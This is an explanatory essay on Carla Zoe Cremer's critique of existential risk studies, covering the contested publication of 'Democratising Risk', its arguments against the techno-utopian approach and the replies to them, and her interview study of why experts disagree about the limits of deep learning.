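# Carla Zoe Cremer's critique of existential risk studies

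## Who Cremer is and how "Democratising Risk" came to be published

Carla Zoe Cremer is a cognitive scientist and a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at the University of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Her main critique of existential risk studies, the institute's field, is *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper she wrote with Luke Kemp, who was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper argued that existing ways of studying human extinction were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. It called for the field to draw on more kinds of people and to make its policy recommendations democratically. Several colleagues urged Cremer and Kemp not to publish, and people have argued over that advice ever since.

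### The field, the movement and the donors

Existential risk studies is the field of research on human extinction and global catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in the wider definitions that Cremer and Kemp criticise, of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Under those definitions, a civilisation that survives but never achieves much can also count as a catastrophe. The field has had centres at Berkeley and Stanford as well as the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge.

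Much of its staff and money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) traced the movement's ideas to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and early research on the long-term impact of artificial intelligence. Its organisations began in Oxford. According to Kinstler's *The good delusion* (1843 magazine, 2022), the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord met in a college graveyard in 2009 and that year launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their earnings. Two years later they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella organisation for the community. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, advises members on which jobs do the most good.

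At first the movement dealt mainly with poverty in the global South and with animals in factory farms. According to the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), one of its critics, a conspicuous group within it then took up longtermism, many of them affiliated with Bostrom's institute. MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-run future should be one of the priorities of our time. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. MacAskill told Kinstler that he was "much less sure" about the strong version.

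The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom used the idea in a talk at the TED conference in 2005. By this reckoning, cutting the probability of extinction within a generation by one percentage point is worth one per cent of the people alive, or about 60 million lives. If humanity could otherwise last 100 million years and settle other galaxies, the same reduction is worth 10³² lives. Almost every other charitable purpose seems negligible by comparison, which explains both the argument's appeal and the suspicion it arouses.

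Cremer and Kemp think the field was founded on a cluster of ideas they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism, transhumanism (the view that there is value in using technology to move beyond present human biology) and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, regardless of who has it or when they live).

A few donors paid for a large part of this work. The biggest institutional donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to create. By Kinstler's count in November 2022, it had given the Future of Humanity Institute $7.6 million since 2017 and the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre, $12 million since 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism had received more than $35 million and 80,000 Hours more than $10 million. Another major donor was Sam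 Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His Future Fund put over $130 million into the movement in 2022, before FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. Crary put the yearly spending of groups affiliated with the movement at over $400 million, with pledges in the tens of billions.

So the institutes that produced the ideas, the organisations that recruited students to them and the service that advised those students on careers often got money from the same foundation. Kinstler called the network circular and thought it had made the community's culture more uniform. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) made a similar complaint, charging that the movement's circle of concern increasingly ends at other effective altruists. A month earlier, Jamil's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), in Peter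 Singer's newsletter, had pointed to money that goes elsewhere, including $1.4 billion for charities that evaluators expect to save over 340,000 lives. Both descriptions can be true of a movement this large, and Cremer's complaint concerns the part of it that paid for research on extinction.

### Cremer's career and main works

Cremer began as a supporter of effective altruism. She grew up on a farm near Marburg in western Germany, heard about the movement from a friend at Oxford and started going to meetings in Munich. She pledged a tenth of her income to good causes. In June 2017 the magazine Stern published an article about her, then aged 22, and she became a public face of the movement in Germany. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an article for Vox, Cremer (2023) admitted to a few months of a "love affair" with the movement but wrote that she had always refused the label "effective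 altruist". Kinstler writes that she had dropped the label by the summer of 2020, which suggests that she once accepted it.

In 2018, when Cremer was in her final year of a biology degree, a senior member of the effective altruism movement suggested that she move across the Atlantic to trade cryptocurrency on the movement's behalf. She travelled to Oxford for an interview with Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's new trading firm, where all the candidates were effective altruists. The usual argument for "earning to give" applied, since a good trader could send millions of dollars to whatever causes she cared about. People also told her that education could wait, because human-level AI might arrive soon enough to make her knowledge useless. She spent a day on trading exercises, noticed that nobody asked her who she was, and had given up on the idea halfway through the day. FTX later lent Alameda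 billions of dollars of its clients' money.

She went back to her studies and then into research. By 2019 she was working at the Future of Humanity Institute on artificial intelligence and existential risk. She also lists time at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at two Cambridge centres, one of them Kemp's. She seems to have been happy there. Asked what she liked about the work in *Carla Zoe Cremer*, an early profile by the Future of Life Institute, she said "My ideas are taken seriously and my work is appreciated", and added that nobody in the field would hold you back for trying something new.

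Cremer's doctorate took her somewhat away from existential risk studies. According to a biography on the website of the physics laboratory CERN, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, she was to begin it at Oxford in autumn 2021 on a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute. She joined the laboratory of the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. In 2023 she presented a conference poster on learning and helped to run a workshop on the security of systems with many AI agents. In 2024 the Oxford Self-Modelling Group, which meets to discuss how minds represent themselves, listed her as a member.

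Cremer has completed her doctorate at Oxford. Her thesis, *Action in Memory and Memory in Action* (Cremer, 2025), reports fourteen behavioural studies, some on how people's actions affect what they remember and others on how their memories guide what they do. One finding is that people memorise locations better when the action they choose during training agrees with the feedback they then receive. Oxford's archive received the thesis on 20 February 2026. In the acknowledgements, Cremer thanked the Future of Humanity Institute for trusting that her education would eventually benefit everyone, and wrote, "I still take this mandate seriously."

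Cremer's critique appears in six pieces of writing. In July 2020 she posted an essay arguing against "value-alignment", meaning agreement in values and worldview among effective altruists, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Deep Limitations?* (2021) examined why experts disagree about how far deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, can go. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), which she wrote with Jess Whittlestone, proposed a way to identify early milestones in AI that warn of a larger change. *Democratising Risk* appeared on 28 December 2021 on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, and Cremer lists it as a preprint. In February 2022 she gave MacAskill a list of reforms for the movement. In the Vox article, published in January 2023 after FTX collapsed, she argued that institutions, rather than individuals' good intentions, have to keep risk-taking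 within bounds.

### The dispute over publishing the 2021 paper

"Democratising Risk" began as a draft by Kemp and Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who has become one of its fiercest opponents. Kemp invited Cremer to look at it in December 2020. In later forum comments as CarlaZoeC, she recalled finding the arguments promising but thinking that the tone and content needed major rewriting. She wanted to start a discussion inside effective altruism, while Torres, as she saw it, wanted to inoculate other people against it. Torres had also published large parts of the draft separately. The three agreed to part ways, and Cremer and Kemp cited Torres where they used the material. She acknowledged that another reason for the split was that many members of the movement would have discounted anything with Torres's name on it.

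This history later led some readers to doubt her account of how the movement had treated the paper. She answered that the people who objected to publication knew nothing about the earlier draft, and that nobody raised Torres with her as a concern except, perhaps, as an example of what can happen to a critic's career.

That account appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum together with the paper. *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021) reports that the published text was version 28 and had gone through more than 20 reviewers, about half of them picked as scholars likely to be sceptical. Cremer later said that about 30 people had commented on drafts. She wrote that many readers from the movement judged the arguments on their merits and improved them, while others alleged bad intentions and poor scholarship. In her experience, the best predictor of a hostile review was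 how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. She also thought that reviewers had demanded far more proof from the paper than the field demands of orthodox ideas, though nobody can check this without the reviews.

Cremer's most serious charge was that some reviewers tried to stop the paper from appearing, largely because they feared it would offend funders who held techno-utopian views. She said the same reviewers had earlier told her and Kemp that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it did not dominate the field if it did. These reviewers, often senior scholars, said in private that criticizing central figures could leave a researcher unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. In the Vox article, she added that some feared for the survival of the institutions where she and Kemp worked. But in the 2021 post she also wrote, "We don't know if these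 concerns are warranted."

Cremer reports what colleagues expected funders to do, but she names no funder who threatened anyone and no grant that anyone lost over the paper. Nobody in the published discussion produced evidence that her account was inaccurate. If it is accurate, experienced people in the field feared their donors enough to advise two younger colleagues against publishing. That would be damaging even if they misjudged the donors, because a mistaken fear can stop critical papers from being published as easily as a justified one.

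People on the funding side replied quickly. MacAskill, who was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, wrote that it pained him to hear about the pressure and apologised for what the authors had gone through. He offered to fund "red team" work, which deliberately looks for faults, on effective altruism, longtermism and their practical implications. A grantmaker whom other commenters called Nick promised that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his funding decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and was glad the paper had appeared, seeing no harm that would have justified withholding it. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of the movement's donors, wrote that the fund was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas. Cremer thanked Nick and called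 his statement helpful for anyone worried about funding.

These replies are good evidence that the funders had not asked anyone to suppress the paper, and later critics could quote them. They are also promises made by people who had every reason to make them in public. Even a sincere promise of this kind is hard for outsiders to verify, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason they were turned down.

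Opinion was more divided further down the same discussion. One commenter, who thought the paper poorly argued, asked what exactly "tried to prevent" meant and whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". The commenter also held that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. A follow-up in the same vein said that *Democratising Risk* was not a reason to cut anyone's funding. Several others objected strongly to the general principle, and one wrote that if it was widespread in the community, that would support Cremer and Kemp's claims. The exchange makes the senior scholars' worry easier to understand, since funders decide whether an argument is bad or merely unwelcome.

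Other people have since described the same fear. Many of the disillusioned members Kinstler interviewed over two years would not let her name them because they thought the community might retaliate by limiting their funding or job opportunities. Some said people affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism had asked them not to publish articles or posts that might reflect badly on the movement. A spokesman for the Centre denied that members had anything to fear and said it encouraged debate and criticism. Cremer received about a dozen private messages of thanks, one from someone who admitted having been "too cowardly" to write publicly.

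Only one message that Cremer has quoted contains an allegation of actual retaliation, not just fear of it. Its anonymous sender claimed to have pointed out problems, after which "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". The allegation comes without a name, a funder or a date, so nobody can test it.

The record contains no sign that a funder punished Cremer. The Future of Humanity Institute, which received money from Open Philanthropy, paid for her doctorate. It had awarded the scholarship before the paper came out, so the fact that she kept it is little guide to how a new application would have fared. MacAskill met her to hear her proposals. Some time after publication, she wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her. She and Kemp did report losing, in her words, "friends, collaborators, and mentors", but this happened during the months of drafting,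 in the argument over whether to publish.

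## The case against the techno-utopian approach, and the replies

### What the approach consists of

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp define the techno-utopian approach by three beliefs. The first is that a civilisation with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of well-being, particularly if people became "posthuman" and lived far longer, thought far better and felt more pleasure than we do. The second is that missing that future would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that we therefore have an overwhelming duty to make sure humanity gets there, if necessary by exceptional measures. These beliefs draw on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which Cremer and Kemp call the approach's three pillars.

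Their main source is Bostrom, whose definitions of existential risk remain the best known. In 2002 he applied the term to anything that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he changed the second half to refer to that life's "potential for desirable future development", which he measured by technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can fail by this measure in four ways. It can die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it because civilisation collapses or stagnates, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then ruin what it has built. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, gives the names Bostrom used for a similar list in 2002: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

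These definitions have odd results. A nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, but so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. The disappearance of Homo sapiens might not be one if posthumans took our place. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out such a change in human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

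Toby Ord tried to define existential risk more neutrally in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he leaves open what that potential is.

### Unrepresentative values

Cremer and Kemp think that few people share the values behind these definitions. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Utilitarians are only some of the consequentialists, and total utilitarians are fewer still. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

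These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Philosophers do not agree on any moral theory, so a field built on one of the rival theories could fail the same test. The transhumanist survey covers people who joined an association and does not show how many outsiders would agree with them. Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows this. They also cite two studies of public opinion with mixed results. One found support for adding future people in some contexts, and the other found some overlap between lay intuitions and the field's arguments, depending heavily on how the researchers framed the questions. It is still a fair guess that few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp argue that a field which speaks for all of humanity should not rely on one contested outlook, but they do not infer that the views are false.

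Some of their critics replied that the techno-utopian outlook matters less than it appears, because many other outlooks lead to the same priorities. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined someone with no interest in posthumans, who wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years and gives future generations only 1 per cent of the weight of the present one. If each person lives 80 years, that future holds 1,250 generations, or ten trillion people. At 1 per cent weight, they count for as much as 100 billion people today, over twelve times the present population. This person would therefore also put a great deal of effort into preventing extinction.

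The reply works for extinction but not for stagnation. The imagined person wants a steady population of eight billion on Earth, but under Bostrom's 2013 definition that is a catastrophe if technology stops short of maturity. Cremer and Kemp had already made this distinction, noting that many moral theories give us reason to prevent extinction but not all of them support strong longtermism.

Another commenter questioned whether a small field needs to be representative. Longtermists care about extinction far more than most people do, and other moral outlooks dominate many other areas of public life. Everyone may gain if each group has extra influence over what it cares about most. That seems reasonable for research, but less convincing once the research leads to policies such as worldwide surveillance, which would heavily burden people who never accepted the values behind them. The commenter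 answered that democratic governments consult many groups before they make large changes, so a view that dominates among researchers would not automatically become law.

Others disliked the label. "Utopian" sounds derogatory and poorly describes people who work on pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher with five or six years in the field wrote that they had never been much attracted to strong longtermism or transhumanism, and that extinction seemed simply the extreme case of ordinary risk studies. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to match in full, much as we speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ. This method is legitimate, but it makes their claim hard to refute, because they can count any researcher who disagrees as a variation.

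The evidence in *Democratising Risk* that the techno-utopian approach dominates is a little weaker than it looks. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with a different framework had 24. But Bostrom's papers were 19 and 8 years old and the other was only three, so his were cited about five times as often per paper per year. The description of the approach seems sound. Rubi, a commenter in the forum discussion of the paper, thought it poorly argued but found its original description accurate.

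### Definitions that hide moral judgements

Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is very low, and then hold a "Long Reflection", an unhurried collective discussion of what its potential is. His wording seems to avoid the dispute about values, but Cremer and Kemp reply that he has the order wrong. They argue that because an existential risk is a threat to our potential, we cannot list the risks, or know that we are safe from them, before we know what that potential is.

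The obvious defence is that we can protect options without ranking them. Parents keep a child healthy and send it to school without knowing what career it will choose. Cremer and Kemp accept that hardly anyone wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could destroy many futures people might reasonably want. But they answer that Ord cannot intend to keep every option open, since he counts some futures as dystopias and somebody has to decide which ones. One of his examples is a world where ideology or manipulation has so corrupted people's choices that they "completely renounce further technological progress". He separately counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, because civilisation would have collapsed for good. Someone who values equality or virtue above progress might disagree about both. If the Long Reflection ended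 in a decision to stop developing technology, Ord's readers would have to judge whether that choice had fulfilled humanity's potential or destroyed it.

Cremer and Kemp therefore want to divide the field's questions into four areas:

- **Extinction ethics** asks how good or bad human extinction would be, and why.
- **Existential ethics** asks which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future. What people now call an existential risk depends on the answer.
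- **The study of catastrophic risks** looks for the causes and probabilities of global catastrophes.
- **The study of extinction risks** looks for whatever makes human extinction more likely, including those catastrophes.

Scientists could then study causes and probabilities without first settling the ethics. The split would also prevent people from confusing existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, a figure that also covers permanent collapse and dystopia, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. One researcher in the forum discussion admitted to having mixed up the two.

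This is probably the most useful proposal in the paper, and even a convinced transhumanist could adopt it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that it will not remove values from the study of risk. Suppose a government can prevent either a 1 per cent chance of extinction or a 10 per cent chance of losing a tenth of the population. Both risks have the same expected death toll among people alive today, so deciding whether one is worse requires a view about why extinction is bad. Another commenter doubted that clearer definitions would change much in practice, because researchers who disagree about the size of existential risk mostly disagree about what will happen.

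### Crude risk assessment and expected value

Climate scientists and disaster researchers usually divide risk into parts. A hazard is what does the damage, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do so, and exposure is how much people or systems are in its way. Many researchers now add response, meaning the harm that our own countermeasures can cause. Cremer and Kemp object that researchers who take the techno-utopian approach consider almost only hazards, and set aside any that couldn't kill everybody.

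Their example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose the particles have masked a large amount of warming for decades, and then a nuclear war or a solar flare stops the spraying for a long time. The masked warming would arrive quickly, an effect known as termination shock. The war or flare is the initial hazard. Exposure depends on how much warming the particles were masking, and vulnerability on how well farms and governments can cope with a sudden change of climate. The spraying was itself a response to an earlier risk. Together these factors could be catastrophic, even if none of them could wipe out humanity alone.

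Part of this charge was out of date when Cremer and Kemp made it. Beard and Torres describe a 2014 framework that joined extinction research to work on the limits of the Earth's natural systems, and two from 2018 that classified catastrophes by vulnerabilities, exposures and failures to respond. Ord, too, has a category of "risk factors", which make existential catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Cremer and Kemp knew of the 2018 work and objected that hardly anyone used it. They write that a more complex assessment "will be more accurate", but they do not test this by comparing the two methods on any case where we know the outcome. Beard and Torres, who favour the newer approach, call the 2014 framework underdeveloped and say that researchers have applied it only informally.

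The criticism of expected value goes deeper. Cremer and Kemp quote a sum from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which they present as follows. Assume that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future, and give this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Now reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is:

10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

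Bostrom's own answer, which they quote correctly, is "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or only 10²⁰ lives. Different units explain a small part of the gap. Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ refers to years of subjective life in simulated minds, as Beard and Torres correctly report, but Cremer and Kemp treated the years as people. At a hundred years per life, the expected gain falls to 10³⁰ lives, still ten billion times more than Bostrom stated. His more cautious calculation in the same paper is correct. Multiplying 10¹⁶ future lives by a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) gives 10⁸ lives, or a hundred times a million.

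Bostrom's slip made his case look weaker than his own assumptions imply, but it also shows a problem with such arguments. The answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion, so better evidence about the numbers would hardly affect it either. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days for your wallet. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if you multiply the tiny chance that he isn't by the huge reward, you should hand over the wallet.

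Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people have inflated such estimates in several ways, and he begins with cumulative risk. In the cautious estimate, a population of a billion lasting a billion years would produce 10¹⁶ lives, but it would have to survive ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, it must keep the average risk per century below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the coming century is about 90,000 times higher. A small cut in today's risk therefore has astronomical value only if humanity later becomes almost perfectly safe and stays that way.

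Defenders of the field can make their case without astronomical numbers. As Bostrom pointed out in his TED talk, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth tens of millions of lives even if we count only people alive now. If the risk of extinction this century is a percentage point or more, concern for living people is enough to make reducing it a priority. Cremer and Kemp reply that this only sidesteps Pascal's mugging, and that it relies on doubtful estimates, above all for AI. The first objection seems weak, because an argument that doesn't use astronomical numbers doesn't have to solve the problems they cause. The second is more serious, because the argument depends on how likely extinction is.

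### Dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the approach could increase the danger. They single out Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), according to which some future technology will devastate civilisation by default unless states become much better at policing and at governing the world together. Bostrom discusses real-time surveillance of the whole planet as a remedy. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" can send police or drones to stop a suspect.

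Governments have often used fear to gain power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which, controlling for the disaster's size and severity, more people died where executives had more emergency powers available and used them. Even with those controls, this could be because governments use emergency powers when a disaster is already going badly. None of these cases began with a scholar of existential risk. They show that fear of catastrophe is politically dangerous, but this applies to every approach to existential risk, including a democratic one.

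Several commenters thought the paper unfair to Bostrom. They noted that he says he is unsure whether his hypothesis is true and discusses at length how despots could abuse surveillance. Cremer replied that what matters is how readers understand him and who those readers are. He had published in a policy journal, with a box headed "Policy Implications", and had ended a magazine article with advice to people in a position to influence policing or global governance. Cremer and Kemp do leave out an important condition when they write that Bostrom "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance. But that condition offers little protection against a government that wants the surveillance and finds a respected philosopher recommending it.

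Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field neglects the simplest remedy, which is to stop building dangerous things. Bostrom and others prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. They say it is unclear why this would be easier than a ban. Rubi called that sentence "egregious" and asked how more than 20 reviewers could have failed to supply a single argument for the idea. Cremer replied that such arguments exist, that the idea lacked peer-reviewed evidence, and that no paper can address every possible objection.

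This was a poor answer, because the objection is central. Companies and armies have strong reasons to develop AI, and they do so in many countries. As another commenter noticed, a ban that held everywhere might need the kind of global authority that Cremer and Kemp fear. Their best counterexample is the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research without a world government. But no great power had come to depend on changing the weather, so the treaty is limited evidence about AI.

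The approach's arithmetic also supports delay more than "Democratising Risk" suggests. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify postponing the settlement of space by more than ten million years. A transhumanist who accepts this has good reason to support a long moratorium if it makes success more likely, and only a permanent halt conflicts with the approach's definition of existential risk.

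Since then some of the field's best-known figures have come to support a halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky once belonged to a group of transhumanists who wanted to hasten its arrival, so his change of mind is good evidence that transhumanist values do not commit anyone to building superintelligence. In the 2024 republication of their text, Cremer and Kemp still asked why "we rarely ask how to stop dangerous developments", which was no longer a fair description by then.

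Their worry about concentrated power has held up better. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifesto-style documents from Yudkowsky's institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a group critical of the AI industry. It finds that all three give deterministic accounts of AI risk, and that the institute looks to technocratic governance and central global coordination for a solution. People can evidently deny that superintelligence is inevitable and still want a powerful central body to prevent it.

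AI companies have not moved as far. Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. These frameworks are a way to pace development, which is closer to Bostrom's preferred policy than to a ban.

### The paper's place in the field

*Democratising Risk* reappeared on 3 September 2024 as a 50-page chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Hobson and Beard, 2024), which collects work from researchers in and around the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Kemp's former institute. Its inclusion shows that the paper has standing among researchers who already wanted a broader field, but is no evidence that longtermists have changed their minds. The new version kept the 23.6 per cent figure and the citation counts from May 2021.

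The chapter before it is Beard and Torres's history, which divides the field into three overlapping waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and was openly transhumanist. The second grew out of effective altruism and kept the aim of maximising value, but was not inherently committed to transhumanism. Researchers in the third wave study how catastrophes emerge from complex systems, and they hold a wider range of moral views. Beard and Torres count themselves among these researchers, and Torres had worked on the first draft of "Democratising Risk", so they are not writing as outsiders. Even so, their history is hard to reconcile with the account given by Cremer and Kemp, who treat the first two waves as a single approach and write that no coherent alternative to it exists.

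The history ends in 2020, a year before Cremer and Kemp published. By then, according to Beard and Torres, many researchers were already content to speak of "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse" without Bostrom's definitions. Cremer and Kemp therefore cannot have started that change, though they stated it most sharply. Their effect is easier to see in individual readers. One grant adviser wrote in the forum discussion that the paper had led them to put less weight on technological determinism and to want more research on how to influence which technologies people develop.

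## What Cremer's AI research found about expert disagreement and warning signs

Cremer and Kemp complained that the field ranks AI among the greatest dangers on speculative grounds. By then Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about what AI could and could not do. "Deep Limitations?" (2021) reports why the experts disagreed, and "Artificial Canaries" builds on their answers.

### Asking for reasons instead of dates

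In earlier surveys, researchers had asked experts for dates. In the best-known one, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years of 2016, but some respondents were confident it would happen within a decade, while others saw only a 10 per cent chance by the end of the century. Cremer asked experts for arguments instead, because averaging such different forecasts hides the disagreement and knowing how neural networks work does not make anyone a good forecaster.

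Cremer studied deep learning, which trains a neural network by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple computing units. She asked experts what prevented this technique from producing high-level machine intelligence, an algorithmic system that matches average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. No such tests existed for machines, so the experts could choose which abilities to discuss. One of her questions was why we could not yet automate writing the discussion section of a scientific paper.

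Cremer interviewed the experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She wanted variety because she expects diverse groups to judge better, but most of the sample came from AI. Together the experts named 40 limitations of deep learning, including weak grammar and the lack of conscious perception.

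Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists used to support opposite conclusions, and found five. Each side also thought it took uncertainty more seriously than the other did. One optimist argued that some models of progress gave a 50 per cent chance of success within ten years, so anybody who put the chance at 0.1 per cent had to be almost certain those models were wrong. A pessimist dismissed the expectation of continued progress as "blind faith unsupported by facts".

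Interviews like these can show which arguments experts find persuasive, but not how many experts accept them or who is right. Cremer preferred people who lived nearby or already knew the idea of high-level machine intelligence, which may have left out those who think the idea is confused. Several women but no men declined to take part. She did all the interviewing and coding herself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same five issues. Later progress can refute some of her interviewees but not Cremer, because she gave no verdict or forecast of her own.

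### The five open questions

**Abstraction.** The experts disagreed about whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively. A person who understands what a sibling is can apply the idea to any family. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus repeated an older worry that the technique would struggle with ideas like this. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes one reason for doubt, shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a statistical pattern that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It might recognise cows by the grass around them, for example. The optimists in Cremer's sample replied that networks find useful representations on their own, and considered it a strength that nobody had to build in human preconceptions.

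**Generalisation.** Optimists were impressed by how well networks handle test data, the examples that researchers hold back during training. Pessimists still counted generalisation among the skills networks lack, and objected that each new feature seemed to need a disproportionate amount of extra data. Part of this dispute is about what "generalisation" means. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a network can do well on them and still fail on data from a different source. Cremer suspected that her interviewees were using the word differently, and she did not try to settle on one meaning.

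**Explanatory models.** A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent one. Knowing this requires a model of what causes what. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argued that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence without such models, and that the information they learn from is almost entirely statistical. *The many faces of deep learning* (2019) answered in part that a reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, so it can act on its environment and build a model of it. That could take it to some levels of causal inference, though perhaps not the highest. Cremer asked whether deep learning can build compact causal models, whether doing so is practical, and whether intelligence needs them. Optimists tended to think that deep learning would overcome such gaps or that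 intelligence did not require it to.

**Emergence of planning.** Experts disagreed about whether deep learning systems would learn to plan if their environment were complex enough. Planning a house move, for example, means breaking it into steps such as finding a flat, hiring a van and packing, each of which has smaller steps. Optimists thought reasoning and planning might emerge once the same methods had far more data and computing power. One said existing techniques would "certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". Pessimists rarely believed that scale alone would produce new skills, and they thought scaling was infeasible or too inefficient.

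**Intervention.** Cremer asked whether deep learning would need to learn by intervening in a complex, real environment, and whether it could. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table, for example, may learn something she couldn't learn by watching. If deep learning needs to intervene, progress could be slow, because nobody can copy or speed up the real world the way they can a data set. A good simulation would help, but the experts said deep learning could not yet learn everything relevant from one. The optimistic view is that systems can already learn by acting, or can learn enough without acting.

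Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, were also optimists. According to The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021), they expected neural networks to overcome their shortcomings without symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules.

### What progress since 2021 has settled

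The study soon reached LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. The poster was fairly confident that abstraction, generalisation and explanatory models would not be major problems for deep learning, but much less sure about planning and intervention, because the necessary training data seemed hard to obtain. A commenter noted that the interviews predated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and found some of the quotations already obsolete. Cremer replied that no position had depended on a few papers and that a year of progress would not clearly favour one side. In 2023, a reader revisiting her list thought that AI had overcome most of the barriers on it, including grammar.

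Developments since then have supported the optimists, though more on some questions than others, and most strongly on abstraction. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to. A system cannot copy a new proof from its training data, and it is hard to see how it could find one without handling abstract concepts. This also counts against the strongest doubts about generalisation. The criticism that AI learns inefficiently has held up better, since people still learn to speak and reason from far less text than language models need.

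AI planning has advanced further than the LessWrong poster expected. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task the best models could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly 50 minutes. AI agents have since taken on much longer software projects. The models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of plans, and then practised on tasks such as coding where a computer can check the result, so complex environments alone did not produce this ability. The optimists were right that deep learning could learn to plan, though not quite in the way Cremer's question described.

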